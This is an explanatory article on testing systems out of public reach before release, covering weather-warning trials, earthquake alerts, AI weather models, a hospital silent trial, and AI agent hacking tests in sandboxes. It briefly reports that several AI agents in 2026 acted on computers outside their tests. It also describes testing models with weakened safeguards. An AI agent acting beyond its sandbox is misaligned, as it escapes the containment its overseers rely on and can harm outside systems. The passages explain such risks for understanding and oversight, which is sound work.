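# Testing AI systems out of public reach before release

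## What does it mean to test an AI system before the public can use it?

Pre-release testing means trying out a new AI system where the public cannot reach it, before its developer offers it to anyone outside. Developers, government institutes, hospitals and weather services run such tests on isolated computers, with invited participants, or alongside a live service whose staff never see the results. They use what they learn to decide whether to release, change or drop the system. Two examples, one from weather forecasting and one from AI, show how much these tests can differ.

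*The Experimental Warning Program 2022–2023 Experiment Summary* (Berry, Lyza and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at the NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed, where American forecasters and researchers try out new tools in simulated settings. Pairs of working forecasters followed a replay of the night of 13–14 April 2019, when several weak tornadoes touched down in the area covered by the Huntsville, Alabama, forecast office. Some pairs had a new map layer marking vulnerable places, and others did not. All of them issued tornado warnings, within four or five minutes of one another. They sent their messages on Slack, an office chat program that stood in for the Weather Service's own channel and for social media, and the emergency managers who dealt with them were also part of the experiment, so nobody in Alabama received any warnings or messages from the test.

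The AI example involves an agent, which is an AI model connected to tools so that it can take many steps on a task without a person directing each one. In a common kind of hacking test, testers place an agent on one computer in a small invented network, tell it that a file on another machine contains a secret string of characters, and leave it to find a way in. The agent lists the machines, looks for outdated software, writes a program to exploit a flaw, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. It passes if it returns the string. The network is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. The target machine belongs to the testers and stores nothing anyone needs.

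A bad tornado warning does damage only through the people who read it, so the testers can make it harmless by showing it to no one else. The agent's attack can do damage without anyone reading it, because the commands it runs are real and would work just as well on a stranger's computer with the same flaw. They are harmless only as long as the sandbox contains them.

### From laboratory test to general release

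Testing here means using a system to learn about it, under arrangements meant to keep its outputs from having consequences outside the test. Operation means using a system when its outputs or actions have real consequences, for example when a siren sounds, a doctor changes a prescription, or a company's software changes. Release means making a system available to people outside the organisation that built it, whether to everyone or to a chosen group.

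An AI system can be in operation before anyone outside the company can use it. Developers test unreleased models, but they also use them for real work, such as writing code or running experiments. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) call this "internal deployment" and distinguish it from development, when a tool is not yet operational, and from "external deployment" to customers or the public.

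These terms mark out a scale, on which each step brings a mistake closer to people who had no part in the test.

| Step | What happens | Who bears a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | The builders run the system on stored data or set tasks | The builders, mostly in lost time |
| Closed trial | Invited people use it in a staged setting | The participants |
| Parallel run | It works on live data beside the system in service, and nobody acts on its output | Nobody directly, since the existing system still decides |
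| Internal use | The developer's own staff rely on it for real work | The developer, and anyone whose data or services its computers handle |
| Limited release | A chosen group of outsiders uses it | Those users and the people they deal with |
| General release | Anyone can use it | The public |

Operation begins at internal use and release begins one step later.

In the early steps of testing, a failure is mostly a nuisance. Berry and colleagues describe a 2022 trial of warning software in which administrators, unaware that an exercise was under way, installed security patches and shut down all the forecasters' machines at once. The organisers restarted the exercise and rearranged the week's schedule. The same shutdown in a working forecast office during a tornado could have delayed real warnings.

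A closed trial adds people, who are exposed to a little risk. The broadcast meteorologists in the NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed's *EWP Projects* received experimental warnings in a simulated television studio and had to decide when to interrupt the programme. They knew the programme wasn't real, but in the experiment with the replayed Alabama storm, the researchers still gave participants a modified survey of secondary traumatic stress at the start and end of the week, presumably because working through a disaster can distress people even when it is a recording.

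A parallel run depends on separating the new system from the staff on duty. In Mike Smith Enterprises Blog's *Thank You, National Severe Storms Laboratory* (2014), a participant in one weather trial recalled that neither the testers nor the local office could see the other's warnings. Hospitals use a form of parallel run called a silent trial, in which a model makes predictions about real patients that the staff treating them do not see. This separation protects people from the new system's errors, but it also means that nobody acts when the new system catches a danger the old one misses.

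Internal use removes the barrier around the model, but only inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that developers may give an internal model privileges that no customer would get, such as reading the company's private code, changing experimental code, and starting the training of other models. A mistake at this stage affects the developer first. If the company uses its best model to help build the next one, the mistake can also affect everyone who later uses that next model.

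In a limited release, the developer gives the system to outsiders it has chosen and can still withdraw access if something goes wrong. The people those users deal with, however, have not agreed to take part. In a general release, the developer also no longer controls who uses the system, and some users will try to misuse it.

The steps are ordered by exposure rather than time, so a developer may run laboratory tests on a model that its engineers already use every day. Kwon and Casper argue that a model can move gradually from experiment to daily reliance with no clear point of transition. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further on new data and connects it to more tools throughout February. No single change looks important, but by March the system may differ substantially from the one the company assessed.

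Two American state laws of 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish its report on a new model when it releases the model. Large developers must also send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and must review their risk assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", as Kwon and Casper note, so developers largely decide for themselves where testing ends and internal use begins.

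### Why testers keep the public out

Protecting people from an unproven system is the oldest reason for testing it out of public reach, and the least demanding. It requires only that nobody outside the test acts on what the system produces. The test itself can be reported openly. Berry and colleagues' account of the weather experiments, for example, runs to nearly 180 pages and includes the software faults.

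Testers also keep the contents of some tests secret, for different reasons. Developers train AI models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Once a test question and its answer are online, a later model may have learned from them, so a correct reply no longer shows that the model could have worked out the answer. Some findings are also dangerous to publish, such as wording that gets a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, or the steps of a working attack. Testers may have to keep this material secret for years after the system is released.

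Companies also keep unreleased models secret for commercial reasons. Competitors could learn from a model how far the company has got, and sometimes how it got there and when it plans to launch. This secrecy protects the company, but it is hard to distinguish from secrecy that protects the public. If a developer withholds a test result, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the result is dangerous or embarrassing.

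A closed test also lets the developer decide not to release the model. Cancelling a model before release loses the developer money and time. Cancelling it afterwards also disrupts customers who have built products on it, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot recall the copies. If no result could stop the launch, testing can at most identify faults to repair.

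None of these reasons requires keeping a test from the authorities. Kwon and Casper compare AI development with other hazardous industries. In the United States, government inspectors work on site at nuclear plants. Drug trials are closed to the public, but companies must submit protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. But when a company uses an AI system only internally, outsiders learn mainly what the company chooses to disclose, so its tests can be closed to the regulator as well as the public.

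### Measuring what a model is able to do

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block some questions and answers. These safeguards make it harder for testers to find out whether a model could help someone commit a crime. When a model refuses to write an attack program, testers learn how well the refusals work but very little about whether the model could have written the program.

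Testers often work with a reduced-safeguard model, a version with refusals or filters weakened or removed. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request and often use for research inside the company. Testers use these models because safeguards can fail: a user may trick the model, or a thief may copy it and remove the protections. Testing without safeguards helps show how much harm the model could do in those cases. One drawback is that the tested version can be more dangerous than the one customers will eventually get.

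The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which it says it will require stronger protections. One threshold might be the ability to break into well-defended networks without expert help. If the tests indicate that a model has reached that level, the developer's own rules call for protections such as tighter security around the model or access for fewer users. Setting the threshold in advance matters because a company that chose it after seeing the scores, with a launch date approaching, would be tempted to set it just above them.

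Success in such a test is stronger evidence than failure. An agent that returns the secret string has shown that it can do the task, at least under those conditions. An agent that fails may lack the ability, or it may have had too little time, poor tools or badly written instructions. A finding that a model falls below a threshold is therefore partly a judgement about how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities.

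### Technical and regulatory sandboxes

"Sandbox" can also mean a regulatory sandbox, which has little to do with isolated computers. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guidance page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes it as a tool for trying out innovative products under official oversight, in conditions as close to the real world as possible.

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Chapter VI Measures in Support of Innovation* describes a framework in which a public authority supervises a company while it develops and tests an innovative AI system for a limited time. The authority and the company agree on a plan, which can include testing in real-world conditions where appropriate. Each member state must have at least one such framework in operation by 2 August 2027. The European Union set this deadline in July 2026, when it postponed the original date by a year.

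A technical sandbox confines a program, whereas a regulatory sandbox supervises a company and may let its product meet real people. A firm can take part in a regulatory sandbox without technically isolating its system, and a developer can run an agent in a technical sandbox without any authority knowing. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) says regulatory sandboxes are meant to make it clearer to companies how to comply with the law and to spread good practice. Technical sandboxes can serve a different purpose, such as finding out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The same briefing cites a World Bank warning, based on the bank's study of financial technology, that extra administrative burdens and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits of regulatory sandboxes. Among people who test AI agents, "sandbox" nearly always means the technical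 kind.

### The assumption behind closed testing

Keeping a test closed protects the public only if the system can't harm them before release. Kwon and Casper find the same assumption in AI regulation, which took it from the regulation of ordinary products. On this view, development finishes before use begins, the risk comes from use by outsiders, and legal duties start when the product reaches the market. This is close to true for many products. A faulty kettle on a test bench can scald only the tester, and a mistaken tornado warning produced while replaying a past storm doesn't send anyone to a shelter.

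Keeping an AI agent out of public reach before release protects the public only if someone also keeps its actions contained. During a test, the sandbox must contain whatever the agent does, but in 2026 several agents acted on computers outside their tests. When a company uses an agent internally, there may be no sandbox, because the work requires access to the company's real systems.

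## How are new weather and earthquake warning tools tested without warning the public?

Weather and earthquake services have forecasters or chosen users try a new tool on real events, live or recorded, while the public relies on whatever warnings it already gets. The tool's mistakes could otherwise send people to shelter for no reason or leave them without a warning that might have saved their lives.

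### The Hazardous Weather Testbed

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has its Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma. Three organisations run it: the National Severe Storms Laboratory, which does research; the Storm Prediction Center, which forecasts severe storms nationwide; and the Norman office of the National Weather Service, one of 122 local offices that issue warnings. According to the NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed, their directors make up its board, and its main room lies between the operations rooms of the Storm Prediction Center and the Norman office.

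The testbed has two programmes. The Experimental Forecast Program tests computer models of the atmosphere, lately including AI models, for forecasts from a few hours to a week ahead. The Experimental Warning Program covers the last hour or two, when a forecaster must decide whether a particular storm needs a warning for hail, wind or a tornado.

Researchers used to take new radar tools to local forecast offices and try them during real storms. Calhoun, Berry and colleagues (2021) write in *The Experimental Warning Program of NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed* that this worked badly because forecasters busy protecting the public had little attention left for judging a new product, and the offices did not let outside researchers change software quickly. The warning programme grew out of a 2005 proposal to build a copy of a forecast office where lives and property were not at stake.

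Its founders hypothesised that working with operational forecasters would get useful tools into service faster and make forecasters more likely to adopt them. They also hypothesised that researchers and forecasters would learn from each other, and that including the people who use warnings would make the results more reliable and more useful to society. Between 2008 and 2020 the programme hosted 437 forecasters, 61 emergency managers (the officials who organise a town's or county's response) and 38 broadcast meteorologists. Calhoun and colleagues support the hypotheses with examples of tools that improved in the testbed, but do not compare these with tools developed elsewhere, so the claim about speed is plausible but unproven.

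### A trial of probabilistic warnings, step by step

An American tornado warning marks an area on a map, and a person is either inside or outside it. Researchers at the testbed have spent years on an alternative, Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI), which shows a moving area with a percentage chance of the hazard. In WeatherNation's *Hazardous Weather Testbed Allows Forecasters to Experiment With New Approach* (2022), Adrian Campbell, one of the developers, says the percentage matters because someone in a mobile home might want to act on a low chance, before any warning is issued. But PHI gives forecasters more work, because they have to estimate a probability for each storm, predict how it will change, and keep updating it. A 2016 experiment tested whether they could keep up with this work.

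*Forecasters' Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis* (James, Ling and colleagues, 2020) describes one such test. The organisers chose nine forecasters from a pool of Weather Service applicants, considering their region, position, experience and motivation. The nine came from eight offices and had issued warnings for almost 14 years on average. Three took part in each of the test's three weeks.

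Forecasters spent the first day of each week on tutorials and practice with the new tool. Stumpf, Smith and colleagues report in *The Experimental Warning Program's 2011 and 2012 Spring Experiments* that, for the earlier experiments of 2012, forecasters also did a training shift at their own offices before travelling.

On each of the next three days, the forecasters worked through a recorded storm and then turned to live weather somewhere in the country. The recordings covered large rotating storms with tornadoes near Oklahoma City, merging storms around Huntsville, Alabama, and small, short-lived storms scattered around Atlanta. A session lasted one and a half to two hours. The testbed's software plays back recorded data at a controlled pace, as if the storm were happening now, and can give the data a false date so forecasters are less likely to recognise a famous outbreak.

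One forecaster handled tornadoes, another wind and hail, and the third lightning, and they swapped roles every day. Each had the Weather Service's standard display on one screen and the PHI tool on the other. For wind, hail and lightning, the software outlined storms and suggested probabilities, which the forecaster could accept, adjust or replace. The tornado forecaster had to create both without suggestions. Clicking "issue" sent the result only to a display in another room of the testbed, where emergency managers and broadcasters used it to make decisions. In trials like this one, emergency managers decide what they would do for a place about the size of the one they serve at home, while broadcasters take turns presenting on air and answering social media.

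After every session the forecasters filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about workload. Participants rate six factors from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. They also compare the factors in 15 pairs, choosing the more important one in each. A factor's weight is the number of times it is chosen, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings. The researchers also recorded every screen and timed each step.

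The average workload score was 49.9 according to the paper's text and 46.6 according to its abstract. James and colleagues considered this acceptable because it was close to the average across 237 earlier publications. Tornadoes scored 58, lightning 47, and wind and hail 44. Updating a tornado area took five minutes on average, compared with less than three for wind and hail. Forecasters said they could comfortably manage four or five areas at a time. The lightning forecaster handled 14 or 15 in a typical case, although not all at once. Nine people are too few to show whether tornadoes took more work because they were the only hazard without automation or because they are the most dangerous and fastest-changing of the three.

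The discussions after each session revealed a fault that no score would have identified. When two storms merged, the software sometimes merged their areas without notice, and the forecaster's notes disappeared. By the second week, the developers had changed the software to show the proposed merger in blue and wait for a response. Changing the tool between weeks improved it, but it also meant that the second group of forecasters tested a slightly different version from the first.

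### The 2022 and 2023 trials

Forecasters tested later versions of PHI in 2022 and 2023, this time over the internet. Berry and colleagues give the number of participants as 27 in one place and 37 in another, perhaps because some people took part in both years. Unsteady storm tracking had made warning areas stretch and shrink from one minute to the next. By 2023 the developers had steadied the tracking and added alerts for storms that needed attention. In more than 80% of forecasts, participants started from the software's suggestion and changed it slightly.

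Forecasters who came back in 2023 reported a noticeably lower workload than the year before. Practice probably explains most of the improvement, rather than the new software being easier to use, because forecasters who were new in 2023 reported about the same workload as first-timers had in 2022. Berry and colleagues point out that the returning forecasters may also have been the ones who had enjoyed taking part the first time.

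Forecasters in the trial also said at what probability they would issue a warning. Their answers ranged from 25% to 60% for tornadoes and from 40% to 75% for severe thunderstorms. This suggests that two forecasters who agree about a storm could still disagree about whether to warn. Under the present system, the public can't see this disagreement because it sees only the warning.

The experiment with the map layer of vulnerable places involved 29 forecasters and 36 emergency managers over five weeks. Pairs of forecasters rotated through three conditions: the map layer, a set of new graphics showing when storms were likely to arrive, or both. After each of eight recorded cases, they completed surveys on their workload and confidence. As the Alabama case showed, the map layer did not change when they issued tornado warnings. In another case, a tornado formed suddenly. Early results showed that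 every pair issued a warning, but only those with the map layer marked the storm as particularly dangerous. The layer seems to have changed what forecasters wrote in their warnings more than whether they issued them.

### From trial results to adoption

Workload scores don't measure accuracy, so researchers also compare the warnings with what the storms did, using three main measures. The probability of detection is the share of actual events that had a warning. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings with no event. Lead time is how long before the event the warning came. If ten tornadoes occur and a forecaster issues twelve warnings, eight of which each match a different tornado, the probability of detection is 0.8 and the false alarm ratio is 4 in 12, or 0.33. A forecaster can raise the probability of detection by issuing more warnings, but this usually raises the false alarm ratio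 too. Even experts issue many false alarms in a major outbreak. Gillespie (2021) cites a false alarm ratio of 0.29 for the tornado warnings of 3 May 1999.

Researchers give a tool to some forecasters and withhold it from others to find out what it contributes. In one series of radar trials, some forecasters received new scans every four and a half minutes and others at least once a minute. Those with faster updates detected more of the severe weather and warned of it earlier.

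A 2014 trial of a commercial lightning service was less encouraging. Eighteen forecasters each worked alone through six recorded cases, with the amount of data assigned at random: radar only, radar and lightning data, or both plus storm tracking and automatic alerts. All three groups performed about equally well, though the group with radar and lightning data did slightly better. In 2015, 31 forecasters tried the service on live storms. They liked the lightning data, but several said the automatic alerts cluttered the screen and were wrong too often to help.

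A tool that does well in a trial does not automatically go into service. Calhoun and colleagues describe several outcomes of such trials, and the 2023 trial shows the latest status of Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI).

| Tool | What the trials found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for sudden rises in a storm's lightning | A single alarm level did not suit every storm, so developers added trends and a five-minute maximum | It entered service in 2020, after trials from 2013 to 2016 |
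| First display for a new satellite's lightning sensor | It put lightning in the wrong place and was hard to read | Researchers advised against sending it to forecast offices until both problems were fixed, and forecasters tested a new version in 2018 and 2019 |
| Three-dimensional analysis of winds inside storms | Forecasters gained confidence and often warned earlier, but the data arrived up to five minutes late | Work to bring it into service stopped |
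| PHI | Forecasters could use it alongside warnings, with help from automation | It remained experimental, and developers planned to try a fully automatic version in local offices |

Forecasters liked the wind analysis and it often helped them, but new radar scans came in before the analysis of the old ones was ready. Testers could easily have missed this delay in a laboratory test on stored data, because nobody would have been waiting for the results.

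### ShakeAlert's test users

An earthquake early warning system detects the first waves near the source and sends a message that can arrive before the strong shaking, usually by a few seconds to a few tens of seconds. Its developers can replay recordings of past earthquakes, but to find out whether the whole system works, from sensor to screen, they have to leave it running and wait for a real earthquake.

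The developers of ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system for the American west coast, tested it for years without sending alerts to the public. According to PNSN, the seismic network for the Pacific Northwest, development began in 2006 and the first live demonstration system began in California in January 2012. Selected test users, known as beta users, then received real alerts as they happened. According to *Earthquake Early Warning Beta Users*, they reported on how well the system performed and how their organisations might use it.

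The alerts appeared as pop-ups on the users' computers. Caltech's *ShakeAlert No Longer Just a Prototype* reports that the system detected thousands of earthquakes over a few years, only two of which caused damage. In the magnitude 5.1 La Habra earthquake of 2014, it began sending alerts within four seconds. In the magnitude 6.0 South Napa earthquake later that year, users in Berkeley had five seconds' warning before the waves reached them, while their neighbours had none. The public still has the old warning service during a closed weather trial, but California had no public earthquake alerts.

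The US Geological Survey could not easily stop users of its pop-up earthquake alert software from telling others about an alert, so it relied on rules. Its *EEWDisplay Operations Guide* (2023) restricts passing on alerts without written consent and prohibits taking critical actions or making important decisions based on the display. The guide dates from after public alerting began, but it shows how the agency keeps a demonstration display separate from a service that people can depend on.

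ShakeAlert's developers had to test changes without disturbing the alerts that users were already receiving. *Earthquake Early Warning ShakeAlert System* (Cochran, Kohler and colleagues) describes a separate platform, introduced in 2016, for checking that modified code worked and measuring how well it performed. In late 2018 the system moved to limited operation, and institutions began to alert their staff and take automatic actions. Statewide public testing in California began on 17 October 2019, almost eight years after the first demonstration system went live.

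### Earthquake forecasts fixed in advance

ShakeAlert reacts to an earthquake that has already started, whereas earthquake forecasting estimates how likely earthquakes are in each area over the next day, year or five years. Testing a forecasting model against past earthquakes can be misleading, because someone who knows where they occurred can adjust the model until it fits them, sometimes without meaning to. The good fit is then weak evidence that the model can forecast future earthquakes.

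In the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international research project, scientists submit a finished model to a testing centre and cannot change it afterwards. The centre runs the model automatically and scores it only on earthquakes that happen after it was submitted. A model for next-day forecasts can still take in each day's new earthquakes, but its developers cannot change how it uses them. SCEC's *Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP)* describes centres in California, New Zealand, Japan, China and Europe with 442 models under evaluation.

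The scoring rewards a model for expecting earthquakes where they occur. Each model divides the region into small cells and gives the expected number of earthquakes in each. Suppose model A expects 0.02 earthquakes in a certain cell tomorrow and model B expects 0.01. If an earthquake happens there, A gains the natural logarithm of 0.02/0.01 over B, or about 0.69. A model could cheat by expecting earthquakes everywhere, so the comparison also subtracts the difference between the total numbers the two models expected. Dividing the result by the number of earthquakes gives the average information gain per earthquake:

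gain of A over B = (1/N) × [sum of ln(a/b) over the N earthquakes − (total expected by A − total expected by B)]

Here a and b are the numbers that A and B expected in the cell where each earthquake occurred.

Testing models on earthquakes that happen after the models are finalized has changed conclusions. Some researchers multiplied several earthquake forecasts for California together to make hybrids, which looked better than the leading single model on past earthquakes. On later earthquakes, none of the hybrids was significantly more informative than that model.

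The longest of these tests covers next-day forecasts for California. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* reports that CSEP ran 27 models automatically from August 2007 to August 2018. Bayona, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) evaluated 24 models in *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California*, partly to find out whether small earthquakes help to forecast larger ones. Another abstract from the project, *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of 1-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California*, reports nearly 600 earthquakes in the test data, including one of magnitude 7.2 in 2010. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025) have since made the forecasts public in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*. New models can be compared with these forecasts,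 although their developers have the advantage of already knowing which earthquakes occurred.

### What closed trials miss

The most dangerous events are rare, so a trial may end before one happens. Weather researchers run many of their experiments in spring, when severe storms are most common, and can set the workstations to cover any part of the country. In the 2015 lightning trial, they chose locations each day based on the chance of severe weather and covered 42 local warning areas. They also replay past storms. Earthquake researchers run their models for years and include smaller earthquakes, from about magnitude 4 in the Californian test.

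These remedies produce more events, but the sample isn't typical. A forecaster who works only on days when severe weather seems likely sees far more tornadoes and far fewer quiet days than one in an ordinary office, so a false alarm ratio measured this way may be too low. The 2014 and 2016 trials included marginal storms partly to show how a tool performs when the right answer is less obvious. For earthquakes, a model that does well on magnitude 4 may still do badly on magnitude 7, and even ten years of data contain very few earthquakes that large.

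Participants also know that they are in an exercise and that nobody will die if they make a mistake, which may make them bolder or less careful. Because they apply for a place, they may be keener on new tools than their colleagues. Few forecasters take part, and NOAA's *GOES-R and JPSS Proving Ground Demonstration at the Hazardous Weather Testbed* lists only 17 in its 2025 experiment, alongside 18 product developers and visiting scientists. With a developer nearby, a forecaster may get better help than any office could provide, and may find it harder to say that the product is useless.

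Researchers respond by recruiting from different regions, using anonymous surveys, and recording what participants do as well as what they say. Rotating the same forecasters through different conditions helps more, because the difference between conditions can still be informative even if everyone is a little bolder than usual in all of them. That difference does not show how forecasters would behave with lives at stake, and making the exercise more stressful would bring back the problem that led researchers to move testing out of forecast offices.

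The public's reaction is the hardest thing to test, because the public never receives the test warnings. The testbed uses emergency managers and broadcasters as the nearest substitute. NSSL's *What have we learned?* (2020) reports that more than 40 emergency managers had taken part since 2016, and that before arriving they answered questions about how they make decisions. A 2022 trial of new storm outlooks also included eight members of the public. Researchers have tried to fill the gap by surveying the public each year about how they receive, understand and respond to tornado warnings, and in 2020 they showed the results to forecasters in the testbed. But people may act differently in a real storm than they say they would when shown a percentage on a map.

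Earthquake services have gone further by rehearsing with the public. SmartCitiesWorld's *San Francisco's BART tests earthquake early warning system* describes a 15-minute demonstration in which the region's trains slowed to 27 miles an hour while announcements told passengers about the test. In 2019, California began testing ShakeAlert statewide, sending warnings to the public through the federal wireless alert system and a phone app, as USGS's *All systems go for first statewide testing of ShakeAlert* (2019) announced. Just over half of the planned 1,675 sensors were working then, according to PreventionWeb's article of the same title, and some people near an earthquake would feel it before the alert arrived. The test allowed agencies to learn how people responded to real alerts, but people could be harmed by acting on a wrong one.

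## How are AI forecasting and alarm systems tried out before anyone acts on them?

Weather services and hospitals run a new AI model on live data alongside their existing system and compare its predictions with what happens. The existing system stays in service, and the testers choose their measures of success in advance, as in earthquake trials. Hospitals also hide the new model's output from the staff treating patients. Weather services have been less strict about this, and the public could see one leading AI weather model's forecasts throughout its trial.

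### An AI weather model enters service

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes global forecasts for the weather services of 35 countries. Its main model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. Its AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), learned from weather records since 1979. AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and uses that prediction to make the next one. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025), it can produce a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single processor.

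ECMWF began running AIFS four times a day in October 2023 and published the experimental forecasts, so anyone could act on them. It made the model operational on 25 February 2025. Florian Pappenberger, its director of forecasts, said in the announcement that this meant the system was openly available and had support around the clock (ECMWF, 2025). Since the forecasts were already public, the main change was ECMWF's commitment to supporting them.

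Publishing an experimental forecast carries less risk than publishing an experimental tornado warning. People seldom have to act within minutes on a forecast for next week, and anyone who used ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, during the trial could compare it with the centre's physics-based model, the IFS. ECMWF still runs the two side by side.

### Where AIFS was better and where it was worse

Moldovan and colleagues tested an updated AIFS on the weather of 2023, a year they had left out of its training. One of their main measures was anomaly correlation, which is how closely predicted departures from normal weather match the actual ones. By this measure, AIFS was 12 to 24 hours ahead of the IFS at medium range in the northern hemisphere, so a six-day AIFS forecast, for example, would be about as good as an IFS forecast for five or five and a half days ahead.

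Unlike CSEP's earthquake tests, this test used past weather, so the developers could have chosen a version that happened to suit that year.

The result also depends on what the testers treat as the truth. ECMWF often compares forecasts with its "analysis", an estimate of the atmosphere's state that combines observations with a recent short-range forecast. An earlier paper, *AIFS* (2024), reports that AIFS did worse than the IFS on the first day by this standard. For temperatures high in the northern atmosphere, AIFS looked worse against the analysis but better against weather balloon measurements. The analysis may favour the IFS because it is partly built from IFS forecasts.

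AIFS was clearly worse than the IFS at forecasting heavy rain. It predicted amounts above 10 mm too rarely, and at those amounts it scored lower on a measure that rewards correct warnings and penalises false ones. ECMWF also lists underestimating the strongest winds around cyclones as a known fault of the model, although it praises the model's forecasts of cyclone tracks in its announcement. A forecaster could therefore trust AIFS more for a storm's track than for its wind speeds.

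These faults come partly from training the model to minimise its average squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with an equal chance of each. A forecast that puts all the rain on one town has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 20² + 20² = 800 if it is wrong, which averages 400. A forecast of 10 mm for both towns always has a squared error of 10² + 10² = 200. The second forecast scores better, even though it describes weather that will not happen and would be little use for a flood warning. A scoring rule can reward the less useful forecast even if it is fixed in advance. Moldovan and colleagues say they deliberately compromised between better scores and more realistic weather maps.

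### Faults found during and after the trial

The experimental AIFS sometimes predicted negative amounts of rain and forecast very light rain too often. The developers added a final step that turns negative amounts into zero, and used it both in training and in the finished model. To check that the step had improved the rain forecasts, they retrained the model without it, and most of the improvement disappeared.

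ECMWF ran its AI forecasting system experimentally for sixteen months, but the first operational version, 1.0, sometimes produced isolated spots of false rain. ECMWF trained another version to remove them. This version went into service on 31 July 2025 according to ECMWF (2025), and on 27 August according to Moldovan and colleagues. Version 1.0 had replaced the experimental version 0.2.1 at the launch, so if the fault was new in 1.0, running the older version for longer would not have revealed it.

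On 1 July 2025, ECMWF added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025). It put second versions of both AI models into service in May 2026, together with an upgrade to the IFS, and it also updated the lists of known faults for users (ECMWF, 2026).

Besides serving as a backup, the IFS produces the analysis from which AIFS takes its starting conditions. An upgrade to the IFS therefore changes the data that AIFS receives, and a model that has passed a trial can do worse later when its inputs change. Moldovan and colleagues recommend retraining AIFS regularly on recent analyses.

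NOAA followed with three global AI systems on 17 December 2025. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that the single-forecast model needs up to 99.7% less computing than its traditional counterpart and predicts tropical cyclone tracks with much smaller errors at longer range. NOAA's AI ensemble extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours compared with the physics-based ensemble, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). The third system combines the two ensembles and consistently beat both in NOAA's initial tests. These early results are NOAA's own, but they suggest that the physics-based ensemble still contributes something the AI ensemble lacks.

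### A silent trial in a hospital

Hospitals can test experimental diagnoses in a silent trial, which some call shadow mode, since they cannot publish those diagnoses and leave patients to compare them with the doctor's.

The hospital first connects the model to the records or images it would use in practice. The model makes a prediction when a patient arrives or a new result comes in. The software stores the prediction where the treating staff cannot see it, and they care for the patient as usual. Weeks or months later, researchers compare the stored predictions with what happened to each patient. They also check whether the model worked equally well for different groups of patients. The hospital then decides whether to repair the model, drop it or let staff use it.

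Hiding a model's predictions from clinicians protects patients and makes the measurement of its accuracy more trustworthy. If surgeons can see which children a model predicts will need surgery, they may operate on those children more often, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

A silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto found a serious failure. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model meant to predict from early scans which children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidneys caused by poor drainage, would need an operation. The condition often goes away without treatment, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually monitor children with hydronephrosis for years with repeated ultrasound scans, and sometimes with tests that involve radiation or a catheter.

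Researchers trained a model to detect obstructed kidneys using past scans and tested it on a random fifth of that data. They then tried it on new patients from August to December 2020, while a separate research team recorded the predictions. They had chosen the cut-off for a positive result beforehand to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, because missing one could be especially harmful.

The table uses three measures. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy or self-resolving ones that it did not flag. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

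| Test of the kidney model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the past data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after correcting the images | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The original model was useless on the new patients because it flagged every kidney as obstructed. This gave it a sensitivity of 100%, which would be misleading on its own.

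The team suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, a difference a doctor might not notice. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

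Kwong and colleagues made this repair after seeing the data from the first silent trial, so they needed new patients to test it fairly. They retrained the model on the old and new data and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidney observations from 202 patients, in which the AUROC was 0.91. Because the model still wrongly flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys, a doctor could use it to decide whom to examine further but not whom to operate on.

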